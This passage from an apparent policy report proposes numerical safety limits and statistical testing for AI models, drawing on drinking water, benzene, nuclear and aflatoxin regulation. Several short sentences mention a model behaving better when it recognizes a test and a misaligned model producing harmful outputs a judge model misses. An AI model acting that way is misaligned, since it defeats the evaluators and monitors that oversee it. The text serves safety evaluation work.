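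The FDA's additional rules would carry over well. Duplicates in training data increase memorization, so a standard could treat failing to remove them as a violation even if the developer's model is below the limit. It could also forbid developers from blending results on dangerous requests with results on easy ones.

### What is feasible at a reasonable cost

For many contaminants in drinking water, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes two numbers. The first is a health goal, the level at which no known or expected harm occurs, with a margin of safety. EPA sets it without considering cost, and it is not enforceable. The second is an enforceable limit, which by law must be as close to the goal as feasible, taking cost into account. Since 1996, EPA has also been allowed to set a weaker limit if the benefits of the strictest feasible one would not justify its costs.

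In April 2024, EPA set a goal and a limit for drinking water levels of PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals used in products such as nonstick coatings and firefighting foam. It classified both as likely to cause cancer in humans and knew of no safe dose, so it set the goal at zero. Existing filters can reduce both chemicals to very low levels, so EPA set the limit for each at 4 parts per trillion, about the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure in routine work. It then estimated that the whole rule, which also covered several related chemicals, would cost about $1.5 billion a year and bring benefits of about the same value, plus some that it could not express in money.

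The number 4 therefore marks the point at which measurement becomes unreliable, and gives little indication of how dangerous 3 or 5 parts per trillion would be. Water utilities challenged the rule in court and estimated much higher costs. In May 2025, EPA announced that it would keep both limits but intended to extend the compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031.

Cost mattered more in setting the limit for arsenic in drinking water. The goal is again zero, and EPA found that large water systems could feasibly reach 3 parts per billion. But in 2001 it set the limit at 10 because it judged that the extra benefits of 3 did not justify the extra costs.

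Publishing a goal next to the limit would make sense for AI models as well. A standard could set the goal that a model never helps anyone build a biological weapon, and separately state the failure rate on a given test that will lead to a sanction. This would discourage readers from taking the limit to mean that failures below it are harmless.

Setting the limit would require data on how far existing safeguards can reduce the defect, what drawbacks they have, and the smallest rate a test can detect. The smallest detectable rate can be calculated from the sample size. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 1 in a million, a tester needs about 3 million independent responses with no failures. The companies hold most of the data on safeguards. For example, the public knows that Fable 5's new classifier flags more ordinary programming than before, but not how much more.

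A regulator could demand such figures for several settings of the same filter. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day. At its current setting, the filter lets through 1 percent of the harmful requests and blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. A stricter setting would let through 0.1 percent of the harmful requests and block 5 percent of the harmless ones. The change would stop 9 more harmful requests a day and block 40,000 more harmless ones. That is probably a bad trade if the harmful requests are for fraudulent emails, but it may be a very good one if they are for instructions that could help start a pandemic. To decide the cases in between, the regulator needs an estimate of the harm, which again requires the missing probability p.

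### Bands of acceptable risk

A regulator can also start from a level of risk and apply it to every source of a hazard. The best-known American example concerns benzene, a carcinogen that refineries and chemical plants release into the air. The Clean Air Act at the time required limits on such pollutants to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". In 1987, a federal appeals court said in a case about another chemical, vinyl chloride, that "safe" does not mean free of risk. It ruled that EPA had to set the limits in two steps. EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, without considering cost, and could then consider cost and feasibility when it added the margin of safety.

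EPA followed this ruling in its benzene decision of 1989. It presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person, whom it imagined spending 70 years at the most polluted place where people might live. EPA can depart from this presumption because of other considerations, such as how many people are at risk and how uncertain the estimates are. In the second step, EPA aims to keep the risk to no more than about 1 in a million for as many people as possible. Congress wrote this approach into the Clean Air Act in 1990. In 2008, an appeals court confirmed that EPA does not have to reach 1 in a million.

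To turn the band into concentrations, a regulator needs to know how potent the chemical is. EPA estimates that a lifetime of breathing air with 1 microgram of benzene per cubic meter adds a cancer risk of between 2.2 and 7.8 in a million. Dividing the two ends of the band by these figures gives:

- for 1 in 10,000, a concentration of 13 to 45 micrograms per cubic meter
- for 1 in a million, a concentration of 0.13 to 0.45 micrograms per cubic meter

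Above the first range, a plant would normally have to cut its emissions whatever the cost. Between the two, EPA weighs the cost of each further cut.

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators use a band with the same two numbers. The regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, many industries must reduce risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. However, the British numbers are for yearly risk, while the benzene numbers are for lifetime risk. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 in 140 over 70 years.

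Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The thresholds agree fairly well on the risk to one person, but they differ so much on large accidents that someone setting a threshold for AI catastrophes could find a precedent for almost any number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths is 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous goods in Britain and 1 in 100 billion for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for a hundred.

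A band requires less precise data than a single limit, since a regulator only has to sort each model into one of three zones. But the benzene band spans a factor of 100, while the limit for fraudulent emails above varied by a factor of 1,000 depending on one unknown probability. With that much uncertainty, the same model could plausibly belong in any of the three zones. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, Zamalloa-Chion (2025) collects thresholds from fields such as dams, bridges, cars and rockets and argues that AI developers should be at least as careful. The paper also warns of "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

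Koessler and colleagues recommend a more modest use, in which developers state how much risk is acceptable and use that level to decide which capabilities call for additional safeguards. Developers would then base day-to-day decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than the probability of a disaster. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk targets to work out technical requirements. The same method could give a limit on unsafe outputs, as long as the standard states that the link between that limit and the acceptable risk is a rough estimate.

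A standard would also have to specify which harms a band covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They now allow 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total. If an AI standard set separate allowances for cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and a dozen other harms, a developer could meet every one and still pose a large total risk. Ten developers, each allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000, could together create a risk of 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues point out that if a standard counted only what a new model adds to the risk from existing ones, each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

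### Who should choose

All four methods depend on a judgment about how much harm is worth accepting for a given benefit. Animal experiments yield a limit of 96 nanograms of NDMA only after someone has chosen 1 in 100,000 as the acceptable risk. Reactors work the same way in the United States and France, but Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the United States requires nuclear operators to keep the yearly risk of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000, while France's threshold is stricter.

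The main argument for leaving this judgment to elected government is that the people who bear the risk are often not the people who buy the product. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent email written with a chatbot never agreed to the chatbot's terms of service, but they can vote. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set such thresholds, and better incentives, because the harm falls on outsiders. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, and that companies have to prove they stay within it. For AI, they found mainly self-governance by companies and voluntary commitments. Agency staff are not elected, but they work under laws that elected legislators wrote and can change.

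Elected politicians can also choose badly. Congress took 38 years to remove pesticides from the Delaney Clause, and the order against Fable 5 came within about a day of the warning that prompted it.

A committee of experts would probably be steadier, understand the measurements better, and could revise a limit without waiting for a legislature. ICH works roughly this way, and patients have benefited from its rules. But a toxicologist has no special authority on how many cancers a cheaper drug is worth, and neither does a machine learning researcher on how much fraud a better chatbot is worth. Another problem in AI is that many of the people who know the most about advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

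Developers have the most information, can act the fastest, and already make the choice implicitly whenever they release a model. But they profit from a lax limit, and a developer that sets a strict one may lose customers to a competitor that does not. If a developer also estimates its own risk, it can meet almost any threshold by making optimistic assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that developers ask different assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the overall estimate.

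The NDMA calculation suggests a sensible way to divide the work. An elected government, or an agency it has explicitly mandated, should decide the tolerable risk, whom it applies to, and how to weigh it against the benefits. Experts should translate that decision into a defect rate and a test. Developers should supply the data and show that their models comply. These roles will sometimes overlap. Whether NDMA has a threshold is a scientific question, but as long as scientists disagree, choosing between 96 and 5,800 nanograms is partly a decision about how cautious to be. When the range is that wide, experts should give it to the officials accountable for the decision and explain what each end assumes.

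A common objection to numerical limits is that they hide a political choice behind technical language, and this is often true. Few patients who read that a tablet contains less than 0.3 parts per million of NDMA will realize that regulators have accepted one additional cancer per 100,000 people. Deaths and financial losses are also easier to put into a formula than discrimination or the slow spread of false beliefs, so a regulator that looks only at the formula will neglect the harms that are harder to count.

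However, if a law requires "acceptable" risk without giving a number, somebody still has to decide what is acceptable, perhaps a product manager the week before a release, and the public may never learn what they decided. A number with a published derivation is easier to challenge. Critics who think 1 in 100,000 is too lenient for NDMA can propose 1 in a million and calculate that the limit would fall to 9.6 nanograms, while those who doubt that risk is proportional to dose can dispute that assumption. An AI standard should therefore state the accepted risk, the assumptions used to derive the limit from it, the alternatives rejected, and the body that made the choice.

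## Designing the test that shows a limit is met

After choosing a limit, a regulator needs a way to tell which products meet it, usually from a small sample. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a sample from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot by a rule everyone knew beforehand. Food inspectors have used this method for decades, and China already has a sampling plan for chatbots.

Aflatoxin in peanuts is a useful example because samples of peanuts are unusually misleading, and researchers have measured by how much.

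### Sampling peanuts for aflatoxin

Aflatoxin, a toxin produced by molds, can reach very high levels in a few peanuts while most contain none. Whitaker and Slate (2012), in *Comparing the USDA/AMS Subsampling Mill to a Vertical Cutter Mixer Type Mill*, cite studies in which only about 0.1 percent of the kernels in a lot contained aflatoxin, and one kernel contained more than 1,000,000 parts per billion. A 21.8-kilogram sample holds about 42,500 kernels, so a single kernel like that adds about 23 parts per billion to the average. That alone would put the sample over the FDA's action level of 20 parts per billion, while another sample from the same lot might contain almost no aflatoxin.

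The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses the following plan for raw shelled peanuts:

1. While the peanuts are moving, a machine takes 50 to 100 small portions, from the beginning of the lot to the end. For a lot of 20 metric tons, that is one portion every 200 to 400 kilograms.

2. Inspectors combine the portions and divide off three samples of 21.8 kilograms each.

3. They grind the first sample and analyze 1,100 grams of the result. If it contains no more than 8 parts per billion, the lot passes. If it contains more than 45, the lot fails.

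4. If the result is in between, they test the second sample. The lot passes if the average of the two is at most 12 and fails if it is above 22.

5. If the average is still in between, they test the third sample, and the lot passes if the average of all three is at most 15.

Very clean and very dirty lots therefore need only one test, but one test is not very accurate. If a lot really contains 15 parts per billion, Whitaker and Slate calculate that 95 percent of single results fall within about 19.5 parts per billion of that figure, so a result close to zero would not be unusual. About 88 percent of the variance comes from which kernels happen to be in the sample, 8 percent from the grinding and 4 percent from the chemical analysis. A larger sample would therefore improve the test far more than a better laboratory would.

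Some buyers asked for a second test of lots that had passed on the first sample. In two groups of lots from one supplier, only 64 and 82 percent passed again. In the first group, the average aflatoxin level rose from 1.3 parts per billion in the first samples to 12.2 in the second. Buyers suspected that one type of mill caused tests to miss aflatoxin, but the same thing happened when both samples went through the other type. Only lots with a low first result were retested, and many of those results were low by chance. A developer that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score should likewise expect a worse score on a fresh test.

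### The chance of passing

An operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing a test against the true amount or rate of the defect. The table gives points on three such curves, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calculated in 1993 for a limit of 15 parts per billion. The *Proposed Draft Revised Sampling Plan for Total Aflatoxins in Peanuts*, from the UN food standards body Codex Alimentarius, uses the same limit and a single 20-kilogram sample.

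| True level in the lot (parts per billion) | Raw peanuts, 5 kg sample | Raw peanuts, 20 kg sample | Peanut butter, 100 g sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% pass | 93% pass | 100% pass |
| 10 | 79% | 78% | 93% |
| 15 | 69% | 63% | 50% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 30 | 47% | 33% | 4% |
| 50 | 28% | 14% | under 1% |

A perfect test would pass every lot with aflatoxin up to the limit of 15 and fail every lot above it. The test of raw peanuts passes a lot with twice the permitted aflatoxin a third of the time, even with a 20-kilogram sample. The test of peanut butter is much better, although the sample is 200 times smaller, because grinding and mixing have spread the aflatoxin evenly. Language models are more like raw peanuts, since a few prompts often account for most of the risk.

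The consumer's risk is the probability that a test passes a lot that is worse than the limit, and the producer's risk is the probability that it fails a lot that meets the limit. With the 20-kilogram sample, the consumer's risk for a lot at 30 parts per billion is 33 percent, and the producer's risk for a lot at 10 parts per billion is 22 percent. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, designers typically choose a poor quality level that should pass at most 10 percent of the time and a good one that should fail at most 5 percent of the time. These two quality levels and two risks determine the sampling plan.

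For a given sample, a stricter pass mark lowers the risk of accepting a bad lot but raises the risk of rejecting a good one. Reducing both risks takes more sampling. Whitaker and Slate looked at buyers who required two samples to each contain no more than 8 parts per billion. This cut the chance of accepting a lot above the FDA's level of 20 to between 2 and 3 percent or less, but it also rejected about three quarters of lots at 10, which were legal.

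FAO also applied its figures to the American harvest of 1980, when a drought caused a lot of mold. Out of every 100 lots, 80 met the limit of 15 parts per billion. The plan with a 20-kilogram sample would have rejected 5.6 of those 80 and accepted 6.7 of the other 20. Still, the accepted lots would have averaged 5 parts per billion, compared with 14.4 for all lots, because the worst ones rarely passed. Consumers eat peanuts from many lots over the years, so this lower average gives them much of the benefit of a better test. Users of an AI model don't get that benefit, because they all depend on the result for one set of weights.

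A safety standard for AI models should fix the consumer's risk first. Many food standards start from the producer's risk instead, which *7 CFR Part 43* in the US nominally sets at 5 percent. Leprêtre (2026) reports that New Zealand objected to several Codex sampling plans because their designers had started from the producer's risk, which may make the plans unsuitable for protecting health. One plan that Codex lists tests eight items and accepts the lot if none is defective. A lot in which a quarter of the items are defective will pass this test one time in ten.

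Developers can also fairly complain that a model may pass their own test and then fail when the regulator repeats it. The chance of this is highest, at 25 percent, when the model has a one-half chance of passing each test. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure of passing the regulator's test needs a model with a defect rate well below the limit.

### Critical, major and minor defects

Inspectors of manufactured goods usually sort defects into three classes. A critical defect, such as a bare wire on a toaster, could injure someone. A major defect, such as a toaster's failure to heat, makes the product fail or much reduces its usefulness. A minor defect, such as a scratch, hardly affects the product's use. Each class has its own limit. Buyers of consumer goods commonly tolerate no critical defects in the sample, but a few percent of major and minor ones. Codex Alimentarius has similarly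 advised choosing the quality level according to whether a defect is critical.

A standard for chatbots could count usable help with a biological weapon as a critical defect, a fraudulent email as major, and a rude reply as minor. Without such classes, a model that gives six rude replies in 1,000 responses gets the same score as one that gives five rude replies and one set of weapon instructions. The standard has to define the classes before testing begins, because otherwise a developer that finds an embarrassing response can argue that it was only a minor defect.

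The classes also need very different amounts of testing. For critical defects, where the limit is zero, the standard should state how many responses the tester has to examine.

### How many clean tests are enough

In the simplest plan, a model passes only if it produces no unsafe output in n tests. If the true rate of unsafe outputs is p and the tests are independent, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of a false pass to at most a when the true rate is at the limit p, a tester needs

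(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 percent confidence, a is 0.05. A limit of 5 percent then requires 59 clean tests, a limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. For small limits, the required number is about 3 / p. The same formula gives the eight items in the Codex plan when a is 10 percent and p is 25 percent.

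A 95 percent confidence level means that a model whose defect rate is exactly at the limit would pass only 5 percent of the time, and a worse model less often. It is easy to misread this as a 95 percent chance that a model that passes meets the limit.

The zero-failure rule is hard on good models. With 2,995 tests, a model whose true rate is half the limit fails 78 percent of the time, and a model ten times better than the limit still fails about a quarter of the time. A standard can reduce this producer's risk by running more tests and allowing a few failures. All three plans below have a limit of 0.1 percent and a consumer's risk of 5 percent:

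| Failures allowed | Tests needed | True rate at which a model passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 1 in 58,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 1 in 2,750 |

The third plan is probably worth the extra work for fraudulent emails. For critical defects, few people would accept a plan that lets a model pass after producing ten sets of weapon instructions.

Retesting undermines any of these plans. A model at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so a developer that tests it 14 times with new prompts has a better than even chance of passing at least once. The standard therefore has to count every attempt, and a developer that fails should have to change the model before trying again.

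### When the judge makes mistakes

The zero-failure rule assumes that the tester recognizes every unsafe output and never mistakes a safe one for unsafe. Nobody can read 3 million responses, so in practice a judge model does most of the work. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe outputs that it lets through. If the true rate is p, the judge will flag a share

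q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose a model has a true defect rate of 0.1 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The judge correctly flags 0.09 percent of all responses and wrongly flags another 0.999 percent, so the observed rate is about 1.09 percent, almost eleven times the true one. Eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. A model with no defects would still have an observed rate of 1 percent, so it would get about 30 flags in 2,995 tests and fail.

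Solving the equation for p gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 0.1 percent, which is the true rate. But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the tester believes the judge's specificity is 99 percent and it is really 98.9 percent, the corrected rate is about 0.21 percent, roughly twice the true value. If it is really 99.1 percent, the corrected rate is negative.

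To measure a judge's specificity of 99 percent to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 safe responses, and 3.8 million to measure it ten times more precisely. Even then, the figure might not apply to another model, because a judge will probably raise more false alarms about a model that discusses dangerous topics carefully than about one that refuses to discuss them.

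Chance adds to the error even when the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. With 2,995 responses, the 95 percent margin of error on the corrected rate is about 0.4 percentage points, four times the rate the tester wants to measure. The correction works well when unsafe outputs are much more common than false alarms, but poorly for the small rates a safety standard is likely to require.

A better solution is to have people check every response that the judge flags, which would be about 33 in 2,995. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the false alarms disappear, and the tester only has to allow for the tenth of unsafe outputs that the judge misses. Replacing p with 0.9 × p in the zero-failure rule raises the number of responses needed from 2,995 to 3,328. For a limit of one in a million, the tester would need about 3.3 million responses, and reviewers would have to check about 33,000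 of them. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,100 hours, which is feasible for a large developer.

The remaining problem is measuring the judge's sensitivity, which requires a collection of unsafe outputs. If the model rarely produces any, the tester has to get them from other models or from jailbreaks, and these may be more blatant than the ones the judge needs to catch. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that a judge would not detect.

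### Which prompts to test

FAO recommends sampling a batch of peanuts by taking at least 100 small portions from all over it, 20 kilograms in total. The same weight taken from the top of one heap would reveal little about the rest. A sample of prompts drawn from only part of a model's use has the same weakness.

The zero-failure rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. Suppose one in 500 conversations with a chatbot is in Welsh, and its safety training does not work in Welsh. A random sample of 3,000 real prompts would include about six in Welsh. A test with no failures on three million English prompts would give a bound of one in a million, which would be badly wrong for the service as a whole.

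The most obvious sources of realistic prompts are records of what people have asked before and trials with a small number of users. Usually only developers have such records, so a standard would have to give outside testers access to them in a form that protects users' privacy. Records also become less representative as people find new uses for a model. Even realistic prompts are not enough if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

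Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample wastes most of its effort on harmless ones. A tester can instead test the two groups separately and weight the results by how common they are. Suppose that 0.1 percent of requests are harmful and produce an unsafe output one time in 1,000, while the others do so one time in 10 million. The overall rate is

0.001 × 10⁻³ + 0.999 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

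and about nine tenths of it comes from the harmful requests. Most of the tests should go there. However, this calculation still describes typical harmful requests. Someone who searches for the wording most likely to work is not drawing prompts at random, and no random sample gives a bound on what they will find. A standard needs a separate test for that, in which skilled people or programs try to break the model within a stated budget of time and money.

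Similar prompts are also worth less than their number suggests. If a model refuses to write a fraudulent email in response to one request, it will probably refuse the same request with a different greeting. When prompts come in groups of m similar ones, a common approximation for the effective number of independent tests is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated prompts to 1 for ones that always give the same result. With 100 questions in 30 versions each and a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 prompts are worth about 309. If all of them come out clean, the tester can claim a rate below about 1 percent, instead of 0.1 percent.

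Testing reworded versions of a question is still useful. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated query risk was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the highest-risk rewrite. A test that used only the original wording would have made the model look safe on this subject.

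### Rates too small to count

Counting failures becomes impractical at rates somewhere below one in a million, and at much higher rates if a tester wants to know the risk of each prompt separately. Two groups of researchers have found ways to estimate such rates from fewer responses.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger number. Let Q(n) be the query risk that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that the logarithm of Q(n) often follows a power law,

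−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵇ

where C and b are constants that they estimate from the ten highest query risks in the test. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a query risk above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a query risk above 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then exceed 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should exceed 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts in which nothing went wrong can in this way reveal that a serious failure is likely after release.

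To test the method, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safeguards to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they calculated the probability that a model would respond with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

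The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, this rose to 86 percent. But some forecasts missed by so much that the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and this happened in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of looking only at the top ten, was too low in 72 percent of cases.

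The probability that a model outputs one particular sentence is quick to calculate but understates the danger, because the model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and searched them for a key term. In three cases out of four, they correctly forecast whether the highest query risk would exceed 50 percent.

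These results justify using the method as an early warning, but not passing a model because its forecast is just below a limit. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but a popular service may need a factor of a million. They also assumed that prompts after release would be the same kind as those in the test, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's responses.

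Angell and colleagues examine how to measure the query risk of a single prompt when that risk is very small. To count harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B, they sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 prompts, or more than 3 million in total. Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more prompts after 1,000 responses per prompt.

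To avoid sampling so many responses, the researchers use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events:

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse.

2. They sample responses from the unsafe version, where harmful ones are common, and a judge model marks them.

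3. They give each harmful response a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of responses.

In symbols, with k responses x₁ to xₖ to a prompt, the estimate is

query risk ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / u(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, p is the probability under the original model, and u is the probability under the unsafe version. Imagine that the unsafe version gives a particular harmful response one time in 10, and the original gives it one time in 100,000. Each time it appears in the sample, it counts as a ten-thousandth of a harmful response. If it makes up a tenth of the sample, the estimated query risk is 1 in 100,000, which is correct.

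The unsafe version must not differ too much from the original, or a few responses with huge weights will dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore mix the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the first few tokens, and search for the settings that give the most stable results. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, they could estimate a query risk of around 1 in 10,000.

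This is a real saving, but the comparison confirms the method only for risks large enough to show up in 10,000 responses. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those by counting. The estimate can also be too low if the original model can give a kind of harmful response that the unsafe version rarely gives, because the sample will probably not contain it. The researchers tested single responses from small models that do not reason before answering, whereas many current systems reason at length and carry out tasks over many steps.

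The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester would need the developer's cooperation. It also does not correct the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags a response that the original model gives often, that one error can add far more to the estimate than all the real failures, so it is worth having people review the responses with the highest weights.

The two approaches fit together because importance sampling supplies the query risk that Jones and colleagues need for each test prompt. Angell and colleagues tried this on their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30 percent of them to accurately predict the highest risks among the rest. The test was fairly easy, however, because a random split puts versions of the same question in both groups.

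### Certifying against a fixed failure probability

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a complete procedure for certifying AI systems. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then has to show statistically that the system stays below that probability. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognize pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or camera noise. They take their limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour from aviation and suggest a confidence level of 99 percent.

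The paper proposes Hoeffding's inequality for calculating how many tests this takes. The inequality limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. To keep the error below t with a chance of at most a of being wrong, a tester needs

n = ln(1/a) / (2t²)

With t at 10⁻⁹ and a at 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests, which would take about 6 million years at a billion tests a day. For the same limit and confidence, the zero-failure rule requires about 4.6 × 10⁹ clean tests, which would take less than five days. The numbers differ because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary as much as possible, while the zero-failure rule uses the fact that every test was clean. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. Neither figure accounts for the aviation limit being per hour. A camera takes many images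 a second, so the limit per image would be much lower still.

For each test image, the method adds random disturbances and records how confident the system is in its most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their average and spread are enough to calculate how often the system would give the wrong answer, without counting failures. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system makes a mistake when the score exceeds 0.5. This threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score exceeds it about once in a billion times. A few thousand disturbed images would then support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, although none of them caused a mistake.

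The method's weakness is that a few thousand scores show the shape of the distribution only up to three or four standard deviations from the mean. Levy and Perl test the scores for normality and transform them if necessary, but no such test can detect a departure that begins beyond the observed data. This is a concern because the bell curve that Jones and colleagues fitted to all their requests usually underestimated the danger of the worst prompts. The method also averages over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average, so a strict certificate at 10⁻⁹ would still require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images.

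When researchers introduced random typing errors into sentences, language models' scores often failed the check for normality, even after the transformation. The paper points out that the estimates were still accurate, at 94.44 percent correct against a true figure of 94.61. An error of 0.17 percentage points is harmless when the failure rate is around 5 percent, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

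The procedure deliberately leaves out adversaries and treats failures as random accidents, as aviation engineers do. This is reasonable for a scratched lens. Such a certificate for a chatbot would cover typing errors and accidental changes of wording, but not a user who keeps rewording a request until it works. The braking system is only an illustration, and the paper reports no certification of a real product.

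The first stage of the procedure is worth adopting even without the second. If an authority announces the failure rate and the range of inputs before the test, a developer cannot choose them after seeing the results, and anyone can repeat the test on new samples. For a chatbot, the authority could set a limit of 0.1 percent on requests from a described population, at 95 percent confidence, with people checking every output that a judge model flags. If the judge model finds 90 percent of unsafe outputs, 3,328 independent prompts would be enough to test that limit without assuming a normal distribution.

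## Checking limits along a supply chain

Many companies that offer an AI product did not build the model inside it, just as baby food makers rarely grow their own spices. Testing only the finished product is a poor safeguard. Small samples miss rare defects, as with the Salmonella in the chocolate bars, and laboratories usually find only the substances they look for. A failed test also doesn't show which firm caused the problem.

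Food regulators therefore require companies to control hazards where they arise. The usual method, hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), dates from the 1960s, when the food company Pillsbury made food for astronauts and realized that testing enough of it to be sure it was safe would use up much of each batch. Under HACCP, a company lists what could go wrong with its ingredients and production steps, then picks the points where it can control each hazard. For example, a dairy monitors whether its milk stays at 72 °C for 15 seconds, which kills dangerous bacteria, instead of testing every carton for surviving bacteria.

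Some hazards are easier for the supplier to control than for the buyer. A company that puts cinnamon in apple puree can't remove lead from the powder, so it approves suppliers in advance and collects certificates of analysis, which give the supplier's laboratory results for a particular lot. It also audits suppliers to check that their practice matches their paperwork. Government inspectors test some imports, but FDA's *Post-Incident Response Activities* says that this monitoring covers only a small subset of them and that the responsibility remains with manufacturers and importers.

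The last layer is traceability records, which show who bought which lot from whom. After Sudan Red, a dye not permitted in food, turned up in spices in Britain, companies recalled every product that such records linked to it. According to Food Safety Magazine, these included products in which laboratories could no longer detect the dye.

### Valsartan: a new process and an unexplained peak

In November 2011, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a new process for making the blood pressure drug valsartan to raise its yield and lower its costs. FDA's *Warning Letter Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018) faults the company for not adequately assessing whether the new process could create mutagenic impurities or required new tests to detect them.

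The process created an impurity called NDMA. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains that manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy leftovers of another chemical. The solvent could break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite under acidic conditions to form NDMA. Routine tests did not cover NDMA. EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* notes that regulators had not recognized nitrosamines, the family of chemicals that includes NDMA, as possible impurities in this class of drugs.

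Laboratories did have a clue in their tests for leftover solvents, which show each chemical in a drug as a peak on a chart. Charts from 2012 already had at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would appear. The company told FDA inspectors that it had considered such a peak noise. On June 6, 2018, more than six years after the process change, a customer complained about an unknown peak in the same kind of test, and this one turned out to be NDMA.

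Zhejiang Huahai concluded that only one of its processes was affected. But the FDA found NDMA in batches from a process that did not use the solvent. It criticized the company for not considering other routes of contamination, such as reused solvents, blended batches and shared production lines.

In September 2019, European regulators told companies to review all medicines with chemically synthesized ingredients, and later added biological ones. The review had three steps:

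1. Assess whether nitrosamines could form or get into the product at any stage.

2. If there is a risk, test the product for them with a sufficiently sensitive method.

3. If the test finds any, report it and change the process, ingredients or packaging to bring the amount down.

Companies initially had three years, but sensitive tests were so hard to develop that the EMA extended the final deadline for chemically synthesized drugs to October 2023.

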